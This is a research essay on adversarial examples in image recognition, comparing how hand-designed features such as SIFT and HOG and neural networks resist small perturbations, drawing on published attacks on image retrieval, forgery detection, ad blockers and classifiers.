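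The prediction is plausible because Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo had already shown that fixed edge filters and a linear classifier could score well on Caltech-101 by using regularities that had little to do with the objects. A hand-designed system can use the faint patterns only if its features preserve them. SIFT keeps edge directions but discards much other information, so it may lose some of these patterns. If it does, the system becomes more robust but loses the accuracy they would have provided.

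The skeptics could take some comfort from the conclusion by Ilyas and colleagues that robust and interpretable models would require "explicitly encoding *human priors* into the training process". People who designed features by hand were trying to do something similar when they decided in advance what information a program should use.

Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that teach a new network nothing useful and don't transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the faint patterns in adversarial examples are small pieces of patterns people would recognize, and look meaningless only when separated from the rest.

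### Too many features in too little space

A newer theory blames compression. A network often has to keep track of more features than it has numbers to store them in. It can manage this by giving each feature its own direction in a shared space, although the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this *superposition*. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

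aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ) over all the other features

The second part, interference, stays small in an ordinary photograph because most features are absent. But if 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 makes feature j appear to rise by 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, applied to features instead of pixels.

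Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small models that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Models with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Robust versions seemed to have less of it, and a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But they had no way to change superposition in a real network to see whether that affected its robustness. Their suggestion that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples therefore goes well beyond this evidence.

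*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence about depth. Its basic model has two layers, both linear. The first compresses the input into a few numbers, and the second turns those numbers into scores. Two linear steps are equivalent to one, so the model is a linear classifier whose weights are constrained by the bottleneck between the layers.

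When the bottleneck had fewer numbers than there were categories, the model had adversarial examples, and the attacks closely matched the direction the theory predicted. When it had as many numbers as categories, 1,000 attempts produced none. Whether attacks transferred between models depended on correlations in the training inputs. Without correlations, each model arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced the models into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

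Stevinson and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in larger image classifiers. They say superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but don't claim it is always the cause. ResNet-18 has to choose among 1,000 ImageNet categories using 512 numbers. Oxford's 2012 system had no such bottleneck just before its final classifiers, because its Fisher vectors had about 135,000 numbers each. But SIFT had already compressed each patch of the photograph into 128 numbers, and different changes to a patch can easily affect the same numbers. Neither group tested whether that kind of compression also causes adversarial examples.

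Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how many images a network would confidently classify as a cat. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence exceeded 90%, repeated this many times, and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard ImageNet network, they varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 possible directions, while real photographs of one category varied in only about 20. If the images that a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space of possible images, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

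Salvatore and colleagues tried the same thing with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and the set of matching images was just as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, though this doesn't show which causes which. They didn't test any linear classifiers, but the result for one follows from its formula. The images that score above a given threshold are all those on one side of a flat boundary, and they can vary in every direction.

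## Could image-matching systems built on SIFT be fooled?

The theories about why tiny changes alter an answer give some reason to expect that hand-designed systems could be fooled too, but nearly all the experiments behind them used raw pixels or neural networks. Researchers in multimedia security began attacking SIFT directly in 2009, four years before Szegedy and colleagues published their altered photographs.

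The concern was piracy. Companies were using image search to catch illegal copies of pictures, even ones that had been cropped, shrunk or recompressed. A typical system stores the SIFT descriptions of every picture in its collection. For each keypoint in a new picture, it looks up the most similar stored descriptions, and the stored picture with the most matches is probably the original. To avoid detection, a pirate has to disrupt enough of those matches without ruining the picture.

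Engineers had tested these systems heavily against ordinary damage to images. *Challenging the Security of Content Based Image Retrieval Systems*, a 2010 position paper, pointed out that nobody had checked what would happen if pirates studied the technology and altered images specifically to defeat it. Such alterations differ from ordinary damage much as adversarial perturbations differ from random noise.

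### Keypoints that come back

*Secure and Robust SIFT* (Hsu, Lu and Pei, 2009) attacked the first step of SIFT, the choice of keypoints. A keypoint must have a higher or lower value than all its neighbors, so a small local change that creates a tie removes it. The paper measured how much removing between 10% and 90% of the keypoints damaged three standard test pictures. Their 2010 paper, *Secure and robust sift with resistance to chosen-plaintext attack*, said that an attacker could delete SIFT features "while maintaining acceptable visual qualities".

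They also proposed a remedy: transforming each image with a secret key before looking for keypoints, so that an attacker couldn't tell where the keypoints would be. This remedy was useful only if the attack was serious, but counting deleted keypoints doesn't show that a pirated picture would get past a search engine.

Do, Kijak and two colleagues in Rennes, France, were "extremely concerned" about whether their SIFT-based image search engine could be fooled, so they tested it in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (2010). They loaded the engine with 100,000 random pictures from Flickr, which produced about 103 million SIFT descriptions. They then attacked 1,000 of the pictures at seven strengths each and used the altered versions as searches. The engine found the original every time.

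This table shows what the attack did to the keypoints:

| Pictures | Strength | Keypoints before | Deleted | Newly created | Keypoints after | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1,000 | Weakest | 1,034 | 149 | 109 | 994 | 50.8 dB |
| Average of 1,000 | Strongest | 1,034 | 871 | 605 | 768 | 32.4 dB |
| "Lena", a portrait | Strongest | 1,218 | 1,093 | 756 | 881 | 32.5 dB |
| "Baboon", a close-up full of fur | Strongest | 3,124 | 2,865 | 1,639 | 1,898 | 27.5 dB |

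At the strongest setting, the attack deleted 84% of the keypoints, as claimed. But making a large change in a small area created new high and low points next to the old ones, and SIFT detected these as keypoints. Do and colleagues complained that the 2009 paper had neither counted nor mentioned these new keypoints.

The new keypoints were just as useful to the search engine as the old ones. They were usually at the same level of blur and very close by, at an average distance of 3.2 times the keypoint's scale, or a few pixels for the finest keypoints. SIFT describes the whole area around a keypoint, so two keypoints that close together cover much of the same area and get similar descriptions. In most cases the attack had moved a keypoint slightly instead of removing it. About 160 of the original keypoints also survived in the average picture. The search engine needed only more matches than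 an unrelated picture would get by chance.

A PSNR of 32.4 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square (RMS) change of about 0.024, or six steps on the 0–255 scale. The attack on SIFT failed even though its changes were nearly four times as large as the perturbations that fooled AlexNet, which averaged 0.0065.

The average also understates how visible the damage was. An RMS change of six steps might pass for faint grain if it covered the whole picture evenly, but this attack changes only the areas around keypoints. If those areas made up a tenth of the picture, the RMS change within them would be about 19 steps. Do and colleagues wrote that even a single altered patch caused "strong visual distortion". The weakest setting produced an RMS change of less than one step, but it deleted only 149 of the average picture's 1,034 keypoints.

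They did not conclude that SIFT was secure. They thought the same attack might still work on systems that use SIFT to check whether a picture is authentic. Hsu and colleagues had reported defeating one of those systems differently, by pasting in tampered areas with similar keypoints. They also expected that an attacker who was "very careful about the creation of new keypoints" could find a better attack on image search.

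### Attacks that did hide pictures

In the same week of October 2010, at a workshop of the same conference, the group presented *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*. (CBIR, or content-based image retrieval, is searching for pictures by what they look like.) This time the attacks did conceal pictures from a state-of-the-art search system with a database of 100,000 images. The successful attacks removed keypoints and deliberately forged new ones at the same time, rather than leaving the creation of new ones to chance. The group called the result "a very serious threat" to forensic investigations.

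The two papers tested different attacks, so they don't contradict each other, but the group seems to have been unsure how alarmed to be. In one version of its position paper, the group wrote that it was "too early to draw any definitive conclusion" about security. In another version, *Challenging the Security of CBIR Systems*, it wrote that attackers could fool such systems, "making them useless in practice".

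The new removal method addresses nearly the same problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed three years later. SIFT discards candidate points with low contrast, so the method finds the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that pushes a keypoint's contrast below the cutoff. Szegedy and colleagues instead targeted the network's final answer and solved for one perturbation of the whole photograph. The attack on SIFT minimizes the change for one keypoint but has to deal with hundreds of them, and together even these minimal changes can do a lot of damage to the photograph.

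In 2012 the group moved on to the dominant edge direction, which SIFT uses as the reference for describing each keypoint. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* showed that an attacker could change the dominant direction without rotating that part of the picture. The keypoint's description then changes so much that it no longer matches the original. The group used support vector machines to learn which changes would do this, and again confirmed that the attack worked on a database of 100,000 images. Gwenaël Doërr of the technology company Technicolor reviewed this work in his slides *Content Fingerprinting and Security*, and wrote that changing the direction by a quarter turn does the most harm.

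The step that protects SIFT against ordinary rotation is therefore also a weak point. When a camera tilts, the dominant direction turns with the picture, so the numbers stay about the same. But if an attacker turns the dominant direction without turning the picture, SIFT compensates for a rotation that never happened. No number of tests with tilted photographs would reveal this weakness.

Other attacks were not designed to be invisible. *Security-Oriented Picture-In-Picture Visual Modifications*, also from 2012, dealt with pictures inserted into other pictures, a distortion that was already difficult for search engines. The inserted picture can be small but contain many keypoints, which draws the search toward the wrong result. A pirate may not mind that viewers can see it. The Taiwanese researchers also continued their work. In *Constraint-optimized keypoint inhibition/insertion attack*,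 Lu and Hsu (2012) now treated inserting keypoints, as well as suppressing them, as part of the threat.

Doërr called the first attacks on SIFT-based image-matching systems "rudimentary" and ended by asking whether the subject mattered in practice or was "only an academic mind game". He also had a low opinion of the defenses. Those based on secret keys had no proof of security. Ordinary cryptographic hashes change completely when the input changes at all, so they can't recognize a cropped picture.

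### What the attacks did to the pictures

The best measurements of visual damage come from researchers in Siena and Florence studying forgery. In a *copy-move forgery*, someone copies part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture. SIFT can expose this because its descriptions of the two areas are nearly identical. A forger who knows about the test will want to destroy those matches.

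In *Counter-forensics of SIFT-based copy-move detection by means of keypoint classification*, Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2013) studied how a forger could evade SIFT-based detection of copied regions. They concluded from earlier studies that attacking SIFT features is "not a trivial task" and that most attacks "pay a high cost in terms of visual quality degradation". They had some reason to stress this degradation, since they were about to present a method that caused less of it, but they also measured it.

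They proposed treating different keypoints differently, since a change that goes unnoticed in foliage may be obvious on the edge of a building. They compared this with three simpler methods on 1,338 photographs of landscapes, cities, people and objects. One was a slightly modified version of the minimum-change removal method from Rennes. They repeated each attack up to 40 times, because each round could create new keypoints that the next round had to remove.

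| Method | Photographs with over 90% of keypoints removed | PSNR of altered patches at about 90% removal | Approximate RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different treatment for each kind of keypoint | 86% | 36.4 dB | 4 steps |
| Pasting in similar patches without keypoints | 35% | 29.7 dB | 8 steps |
| Minimum-change removal | 11% | 28.0 dB | 10 steps |
| Slight blurring | 0.9% | 40.6 dB | 2 steps |

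These PSNR figures cover only the altered patches, where a viewer would notice the damage, so they aren't comparable with the 32.4 decibels from Rennes, which covers whole pictures. The minimum-change method left what Amerini and colleagues called "very unpleasant 'dots'". Although each change was the smallest that would lower the contrast by the chosen amount, it looked out of place in the photograph. Blurring did the least damage but hardly ever removed enough keypoints.

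The gentler method had looked even better in an earlier trial on 15 pictures. *Counter-Forensics of SIFT algorithm by means of keypoint classification*, a set of slides by Amerini, Barni and colleagues from October 2012, reported a patch PSNR of 43.8 decibels at the 90% target. On the 1,338 photographs it was 36.4, which means the changes were more than twice as large. The earlier sample was small and the setup had changed a little, so the later figure is more reliable. The slides also describe attacks on SIFT as "definitely not simple".

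One result from 2013 comes close to the attacks on networks. The new method removed all but one of the 58 keypoints in a portrait, and the PSNR of the whole picture was 45.8 decibels. That is an RMS change of about 0.005, slightly smaller than the average perturbation that fooled AlexNet. But the portrait was an easy case in one respect, because the average photograph in the collection had about 290 keypoints. Amerini and colleagues also attacked only the keypoints at the finest scale, which they considered the hardest to remove, so coarser ones could have remained. Removing keypoints also doesn't necessarily make a matching system give a wrong answer.

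The same researchers later fooled a forgery detector that some of them had helped design. The detector reports a forgery when at least four pairs of matching keypoints link two areas of a picture. A forger therefore needs to remove only one keypoint from each matching pair and can leave the rest alone. This disabled the detector on realistic forgeries. The detector is a much easier target than a search engine that still recognizes a picture with 84% of its keypoints gone.

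### Does an attack on one SIFT program work on another?

An attacker often won't know which version of SIFT a system uses. Amerini and colleagues therefore designed their changes against one program, VLFeat, and also counted how many keypoints three others lost. VLFeat lost 91.8% of its keypoints on average. An older program by the same developer lost 80%, and a third program lost 75%. The fourth, written by Rob Hess, lost only 9.5%, and in 216 of the 1,338 photographs it found more keypoints after the attack than before.

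This happened because Hess's program often puts its keypoints in different places, which the attack hadn't touched. When the attack targeted both VLFeat and Hess's program, Hess's lost 76.7% and the others lost about as many as before. The extra damage was barely noticeable in the portrait.

This is a weak form of transfer. All four programs implement the same published method with slightly different settings, yet one was almost unaffected. The enlarged perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues tested caused error rates of 22% to 50% even in networks trained on different digits. The comparison is loose, since one experiment measured lost keypoints and the other measured wrong labels. But hand-designed features gave attackers no obvious advantage here, and a defender could have made attacks harder by switching to another program.

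### Covering the tracks

Removing keypoints can also reveal a forgery. Trees and brickwork normally produce plenty of keypoints, so a textured area with none looks suspicious. *Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection* presents three detectors based on this idea, which look for areas where keypoints are missing or unusually distributed.

Removing keypoints leaves telltale gaps, which a forger can fill with fake keypoints. *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013), a companion to the work on removal, tested five ways of doing this. The fakes had to be plausible in number and position but have descriptions that didn't match the originals. The best method produced a forgery that got past the detector without leaving the gaps. However, adding keypoints changes the picture further, and some fakes had to be removed because they matched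 after all.

Later attacks damaged images less than the early ones did. Cheng, Li and Zhou (2015), in *Sift keypoint removal via convex relaxation*, reported removing keypoints effectively "without introducing serious distortion on the image", although changes can avoid serious distortion and still be visible.

### Finding a copy and naming an object

SIFT-based systems could clearly be attacked, and researchers knew this before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The early attacks on SIFT took more work than the ones on networks and left more visible damage. But there are several problems with concluding from this that SIFT was the safer choice, even though the skeptics might have expected it to be.

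A system could be very hard to fool about copies but easy to fool about what a picture shows, even if it used the same SIFT descriptions for both tasks. A search engine for copies has the original picture on file and may find hundreds of matches to it, so an attacker has to spoil most of them. A classifier has never seen the photograph before and has to decide whether it shows a bicycle or a phone. It combines its evidence into a score for each category, and the attacker only has to push one score past another.

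Szegedy and colleagues also had a gradient from the network's answer back to the pixels, while nobody attacking SIFT in these studies had one for the whole search engine. Several of the engine's steps are yes-or-no decisions, which don't provide a useful gradient. The attackers instead used what was known about SIFT's design to target one step at a time. Some of SIFT's apparent resistance may have come from the limits of these attacks, as happened with the neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked.

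Being able to follow each of SIFT's steps helped the defenders. When the 2009 attack failed, Do and colleagues could look at individual keypoints and explain why in a four-page paper. Nobody could explain in that way why AlexNet classified altered images as ostriches. But attackers read the same description of SIFT, and Amerini and colleagues identified SIFT's published thresholds as its main weakness.

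Most of these attacks also have little direct bearing on the best classifiers of 2012. Oxford's ImageNet entry, for example, used dense SIFT, so there were no keypoints for an attacker to remove. To fool a system like that, an attacker would have to change the descriptors in a way that altered the Fisher vectors and, through them, the linear SVM's output.

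## Do hand-designed classifiers break under the same attacks?

Hand-designed classifiers probably break under the same attacks, though the direct evidence is limited. Changes too small to see have fooled accurate systems built on hand-designed features, but only on narrow tasks such as finding a logo or detecting a retouched photograph. Nobody seems to have attacked a complete object classifier like Oxford's 2012 ImageNet entry, so predicting how one would behave takes some calculation.

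### How a pixel affects the score

Write φ(x) for the list of features that a program computes from an image x. A linear SVM gives the image the score

s(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + b

An attacker can change the pixels but not the features directly, so the question is how fast the score rises when pixel i gets brighter. Where the features vary smoothly, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂xᵢ = w₁ ∂φ₁/∂xᵢ + w₂ ∂φ₂/∂xᵢ + …

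In words, take each feature's sensitivity to the pixel, multiply it by the feature's weight, and add up the results. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the linear explanation carries over with slopes in place of weights, and the largest possible shift in the score is about

ε (|∂s/∂x₁| + |∂s/∂x₂| + … + |∂s/∂xₙ|)

For a linear SVM on raw pixels, the slopes are the weights, so the formula is exact. With SIFT or HOG features, the slopes vary between photographs and change as the attack alters the photograph, so the formula holds only for small ε.

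The answer flips when the shift is as large as the score. The smallest change that works is therefore roughly

ε ≈ |s(x)| / (|∂s/∂x₁| + … + |∂s/∂xₙ|)

Suppose a 64 × 64 grayscale picture has a score of 2 and its 4,096 slopes have an average size of 0.05. Then ε is about 0.01, or two and a half steps on the 0–255 scale, which is very hard to see. If the features cut the average slope to 0.005, ε rises to about 25 steps, which anyone would notice. So whether a pipeline that ends in a linear classifier can be fooled by an invisible change depends on how much the features reduce the slopes.

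Nothing in HOG's basic form guarantees small slopes. *Why do linear SVMs trained on HOG features perform so well?* (2014) shows that HOG followed by a linear SVM behaves much like an SVM that works on products of pairs of pixel values, with a particular weighting. If qᵢⱼ is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ, and qᵢⱼ = qⱼᵢ, the slope for pixel i is

2 (qᵢ₁x₁ + qᵢ₂x₂ + … + qᵢₙxₙ)

This is another weighted sum of pixels, and its size depends on the picture. HOG's other steps then change it.

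### Shrinking the slope and hiding it

Contrast normalization does both good and harm. Let v be the list of edge counts in one block of the image. The program divides v by its length, ‖v‖, so a change that strengthens every edge by the same factor has no effect. But a small change δ at right angles to v moves the result by about ‖δ‖/‖v‖. A block whose edges are a tenth as strong therefore responds ten times as much to the same change. (Programs usually add a small constant to the length, which limits the effect in nearly blank areas.)

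In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) took a photograph of a man standing in a dark room and reconstructed an image from its HOG features alone. The reconstruction showed the wall behind him, a lamp post and a chair, none of which people could normally see in the original. An attacker could hide changes in the same dark areas.

Fisher vectors have a step that can be even more sensitive. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual version, which replaces each value z with the square root of its absolute value and keeps the sign. The slope of that step is 1/(2√|z|), which is 5 when z is 0.01 and 50 when z is 0.0001. Designers added the step because it improved accuracy and because too many values were close to zero, and it amplifies those values most. The program then rescales the whole vector, so the effect on the score is hard to predict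 without measuring it.

Clipping shrinks the slope. Once one of SIFT's 128 values passes the 0.2 cutoff, strengthening that edge has almost no further effect, but an attacker can still change the other values.

Binning and quantization mostly hide the slope. Suppose a program puts every edge between 0 and 45 degrees in one bin, and an edge lies at 44.9 degrees. Turning it by a hundredth of a degree changes nothing, so the measured slope is zero, but turning it by a fifth of a degree can move all its strength to the next bin. Lowe reduced this jump in SIFT by dividing each edge's strength between neighboring bins. A bag of visual words has the same problem on a larger scale.

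A gradient attack can fail even against a classifier that is easy to fool. In an extreme case, a classifier might answer "bicycle" whenever one particular pixel is brighter than 0.501. If that pixel is at 0.5, the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow, yet brightening the pixel by 0.002 changes the answer. This problem is called gradient masking, and Biggio and colleagues ran into it with neural networks in 2013.

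An attacker can get around the lack of a usable gradient in a classifier with hard steps in several ways. One is to try changes big enough to cross the steps and keep the ones that help, which requires only the classifier's scores. Another is to replace each hard step with a smooth approximation, which restores a usable gradient. The attacker can also design the image to fool a different model and rely on it fooling this one too. If all of these attacks fail, that is decent evidence that the classifier is robust, but a proof would need an upper limit on how far any allowed change can move the score.

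Vondrick and colleagues had a version of this problem when they tried to reconstruct images from HOG features. They first used gradient descent, with numerically estimated gradients, to find an image whose features matched a given list. This worked poorly, they thought, because HOG is "highly sensitive to noise" and the search got stuck in local minima. They got better results by searching only combinations of natural image patterns and starting from many random points. Someone who had used the first method as an attack might have concluded that HOG was robust, even though the method probably failed partly because HOG was too sensitive.

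### Simple classifiers on raw pixels

Many of the SVMs and other simple classifiers that researchers have attacked worked directly on pixels, which no serious contest entry did. Attacks on these classifiers test the last stage of a hand-designed system without its features, but people often cite them as evidence about the systems that vision researchers used before 2012.

In March 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a blog post called *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. Karpathy shrank the ImageNet contest's 1.2 million training photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and trained a softmax classifier on their 12,288 color values. To make the classifier answer "goldfish", Karpathy added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to a photograph, which required no back-propagation.

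The attack worked, but the classifier was very inaccurate. Its first guess was correct for 3.0% of photographs, and its top five guesses included the correct label for about 10%, compared with about 84% for AlexNet. Karpathy admitted that the low accuracy made the examples less impressive, and he gave no measurements of how large the changes were.

A heavy penalty on large weights produced smooth weight patterns and made the classifier harder to fool, but its accuracy was only 1.6%. With a very light penalty, accuracy was 2.8%, but the classifier assigned 100% confidence to the wrong category for images that looked virtually the same as the originals. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar trade-off on handwritten digits rather than photographs.

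Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained more kinds of classifier, again on digits: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree (which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about pixel values) and a nearest-neighbor classifier (which finds the most similar training images). They then made images to fool each classifier and tested those images on the others.

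The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the images designed to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The tree was the most vulnerable overall, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which classifier the images were designed to fool. The convolutional network was the most resistant, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. A majority vote of all five classifiers still misclassified 44.14% of the images designed to fool logistic regression.

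The test was rough, so the network's apparent advantage is uncertain. Most of the attacks changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see on a digit. The changes made for the decision tree were about a tenth as large on average as the others, so some of the lowest rates may come from those smaller changes. Even so, the tree result illustrates that missing gradients don't protect a classifier. A decision tree has no useful gradient, but Papernot and colleagues attacked it with a method designed for trees, and images made for other models fooled it too.

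SVMs did better in another test. Papernot and colleagues split the training digits into five separate sets and trained one classifier of each kind on each set. Images made for one logistic regression model fooled the other four more than 94% of the time, and for neural networks the rate was at least 49%. Images transferred less well between SVMs, possibly because SVMs are trained to leave the widest gap between categories. SVMs didn't show the same resistance to images made for logistic regression models.

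They also fooled a digit classifier that Amazon's machine learning service had trained for them, which turned out to use logistic regression. Without seeing its weights, they used 800 queries to build a logistic regression copy, then used the copy to alter digits. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of the altered digits wrong, with pixel changes of up to 0.3. When the copy was a neural network instead, the figure was 87.44%.

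### Attacks on systems with designed features

Ad blockers provided a cleaner test. Many web advertisements carry a small "AdChoices" logo, so a program can find and hide an advertisement by looking for the logo. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) attacked seven ways of recognizing either the logo or the advertisement itself, including two that used no machine learning.

One hand-designed classifier, SIFT, compared each picture on a web page with 12 stored versions of the logo. On pictures from ten news websites, it found all 17 logos that included text and wrongly flagged two of 824 other pictures. Tramèr and colleagues evaded it every time with changes whose L2 norm was at most 1.5.

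Tramèr and colleagues attacked SIFT's rule for deciding when a keypoint matches. For each keypoint, SIFT finds the closest and second-closest descriptions in the stored logo, at distances d₁ and d₂, and accepts a match only if d₁ is clearly smaller than d₂. They added up d₂/d₁ over all matching keypoints and searched for changes that reduced the total. As each ratio falls toward 1, the match becomes ambiguous and SIFT drops it. The total was hard to differentiate, so they used an optimization method that doesn't need a gradient.

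They describe the altered logos as virtually indistinguishable from the originals. An L2 norm of 1.5 is smaller than the roughly 2.5 for the photographs that fooled AlexNet, but it means a larger change per pixel because a logo has far fewer pixels. On a color logo of 80 × 15 pixels, for example, it would mean a root-mean-square (RMS) change of 0.025, or about six brightness steps, which is nearly four times the RMS change that fooled AlexNet. The target was also easier to attack than the image search engine that had resisted the early attacks on SIFT, because a small logo produces few keypoints and an attacker has fewer matches to break.

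The other method without learning was average hashing, which shrinks a picture to a fixed size and records whether each remaining pixel is brighter or darker than the average. Small pixel changes almost never affect the result, so the method would have looked very robust by the measures that most research on adversarial examples uses. This robustness is real, not a case of gradient masking. But Tramèr and colleagues beat the method every time by adding up to three transparent rows or columns around the logo. These were invisible on the page but shifted the logo within the frame enough to spoil the match.

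Some of the smallest successful changes come from photo forensics. Detectors there feed hand-designed statistics of neighboring pixels to an SVM to find signs of editing, such as the smoothing left by a median filter. *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) explains that an attacker can't work backwards from the features to the pixels, but can estimate how the SVM's output changes with the pixels and use that estimate to alter the image.

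*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) reports that this attack succeeded on every detector tested. When the attack stopped just past the decision boundary, the altered images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 54 to 57 decibels. That is an RMS change of less than half a brightness step, roughly a quarter of the change that fooled AlexNet. Since a pixel can only change by whole steps, at least three quarters of the pixels in a typical image must have stayed the same.

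Hand-designed features and an SVM can fail under changes that people can't see. But the evidence for this comes from forensic detectors, which have to respond to invisible differences because they look for faint traces of editing. A program that recognizes bicycles doesn't have to, and good features for that job might ignore most of what the forensic detectors measure.

*Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) describes an attack on Viola–Jones, a popular face detector that compares the brightness of neighboring rectangles. The attack starts with a picture of a face and makes small random changes, undoing any that stop the detector from finding the face. Eventually people no longer notice a face, but the detector still reports one. Because the total change is large, these pictures are closer to the meaningless images of Nguyen and colleagues than to a slightly altered photograph. Viola–Jones stopped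 detecting faces in them when the researchers displayed them on a tablet and filmed the screen with a webcam.

### Neural network attacks tried on HOG

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of HOG for classifying objects in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. They altered CIFAR-10 images, enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels, to fool VGG16, a convolutional network, and then showed them to classifiers that used HOG. The attacks used no information about HOG, and the nominal limit on the change to each pixel was 4 or 8 brightness steps.

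Every classifier lost accuracy, and Hsain and colleagues concluded that designed features provide no inherent defense. But they seem to have measured accuracy on the same images they used for training, which makes the largest drops misleading. This table compares those figures, for one HOG setting, with the accuracy they found by cross-validation, which tests each classifier on images that it hasn't trained on:

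| Classifier on HOG features | Unaltered training images | Altered, 4 steps | Altered, 8 steps | Unaltered new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with a curved boundary | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 33.4% |
| Nearest neighbor | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% | 26.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 23.4% |
| Linear SVM | about 42% | 27.4% | 17.7% | 41.3% |

The accuracy of the SVM with a curved boundary fell from 74.3% to 31.0% at 4 steps, but the attack may have done little more than make its training images unfamiliar. The SVM had largely memorized those images, and it gets only 33.4% of new, unaltered photographs right. The nearest-neighbor classifier did better on the altered images than on new ones. Hsain and colleagues did not try random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the direction of the changes.

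The linear SVM is the more convincing case because it hadn't memorized much. It lost about a third of its accuracy at 4 steps and more than half at 8. AlexNet lost only about 14% of its accuracy on images designed to fool VGG16, though the paper doesn't state the size of the changes in that comparison. One would expect a network to be more vulnerable than HOG to an attack designed for another network, so this result counts against HOG. Evening out contrast over larger blocks reduced the linear SVM's loss at 4 steps from about 35% to 27%.

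The reported size of the changes is also odd. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images at the 8-step limit, where 1 means two images differ at most in overall brightness. Changes that small can reduce the similarity to 0.83 only if the pictures are almost black. Either the similarity was calculated from something other than the pixels, or the changes were larger than stated. The experiment makes it likely that attacks on networks also hurt HOG, but its exact percentages aren't very reliable.

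### Two different pictures, one description

Tatu, Lauze and colleagues reported the first weakness found in HOG in November 2011, in work unrelated to neural networks. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, they studied how many different images share the same HOG features. They altered one picture until its HOG description matched that of another, while it still looked like the original. This is called a *feature collision*. Szegedy and colleagues published their altered photographs two years later, and Karpathy cited the HOG work as a sign that these newer results were "not completely new to Computer Vision".

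A feature collision is in one sense worse than an ordinary adversarial example, because retraining the SVM or replacing it with a better classifier can't fix it. If two pictures have identical features, every classifier that uses only those features must give them the same label.

In one setting that Hsain and colleagues used, HOG reduces 4,096 grayscale pixels to 384 features, which leaves room for different images to have the same features. Near almost any picture, there are at least 3,712 independent ways to change the pixels slightly without changing any feature. With heavily overlapping blocks, HOG produces 1,944 features and the minimum falls to 2,152. This fits Tatu and colleagues' finding that their method worked when the patches barely overlapped and worked less well as the overlap grew. Standard HOG overlaps its blocks, so it was probably harder to fool in this way than the most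 dramatic examples suggest.

Neural networks also reduce a photograph to far fewer numbers before classifying it, so the same counting argument applies to them, and feature collisions aren't unique to HOG. But the collisions in HOG show that choosing features by hand doesn't necessarily prevent them.

### Did people understand the designed features better?

The skeptics valued being able to explain why each part of a system was there, and for SIFT and HOG they could. It was harder to explain why a system gave a particular wrong answer. In 2013 Vondrick and colleagues wrote that vision researchers are "often unable to explain the failures of object detection systems". Some researchers blamed the features, while others blamed the training images or the learning algorithm.

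Their example was a detector based on HOG and a linear SVM that confidently found a car in a patch of sea water. To find out why, they built a program that turns HOG features back into a picture. From roughly a million samples, the program learns about a thousand pairs of patterns, each pairing a piece of an image with its HOG features. It then represents new features as a mixture of the HOG patterns and adds up the matching image patterns.

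The reconstruction of the sea water looked like a car. The same was true of other confident mistakes, including buses that the detector had labeled as chairs. Nobody had altered these photographs. The detector had made a reasonable decision from features that happened to resemble those of the wrong object, and Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more training data probably wouldn't fix it. (The reconstruction isn't unique. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, later recovered several natural images from one set of features.)

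They also tested whether people could read HOG features, which papers usually displayed as a grid of small black-and-white strokes. Online workers choosing among 20 object categories got 19.1% right from these diagrams. Doctoral students in computer vision at MIT got 23.3% right, even though they could explain how to compute every stroke. With the reconstructions, the online workers got 38.3% right.

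In a further test, people judged whether a reconstruction showed a given object, and Vondrick and colleagues compared them with the detector. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Object | People looking at reconstructions | Detector using HOG |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 |

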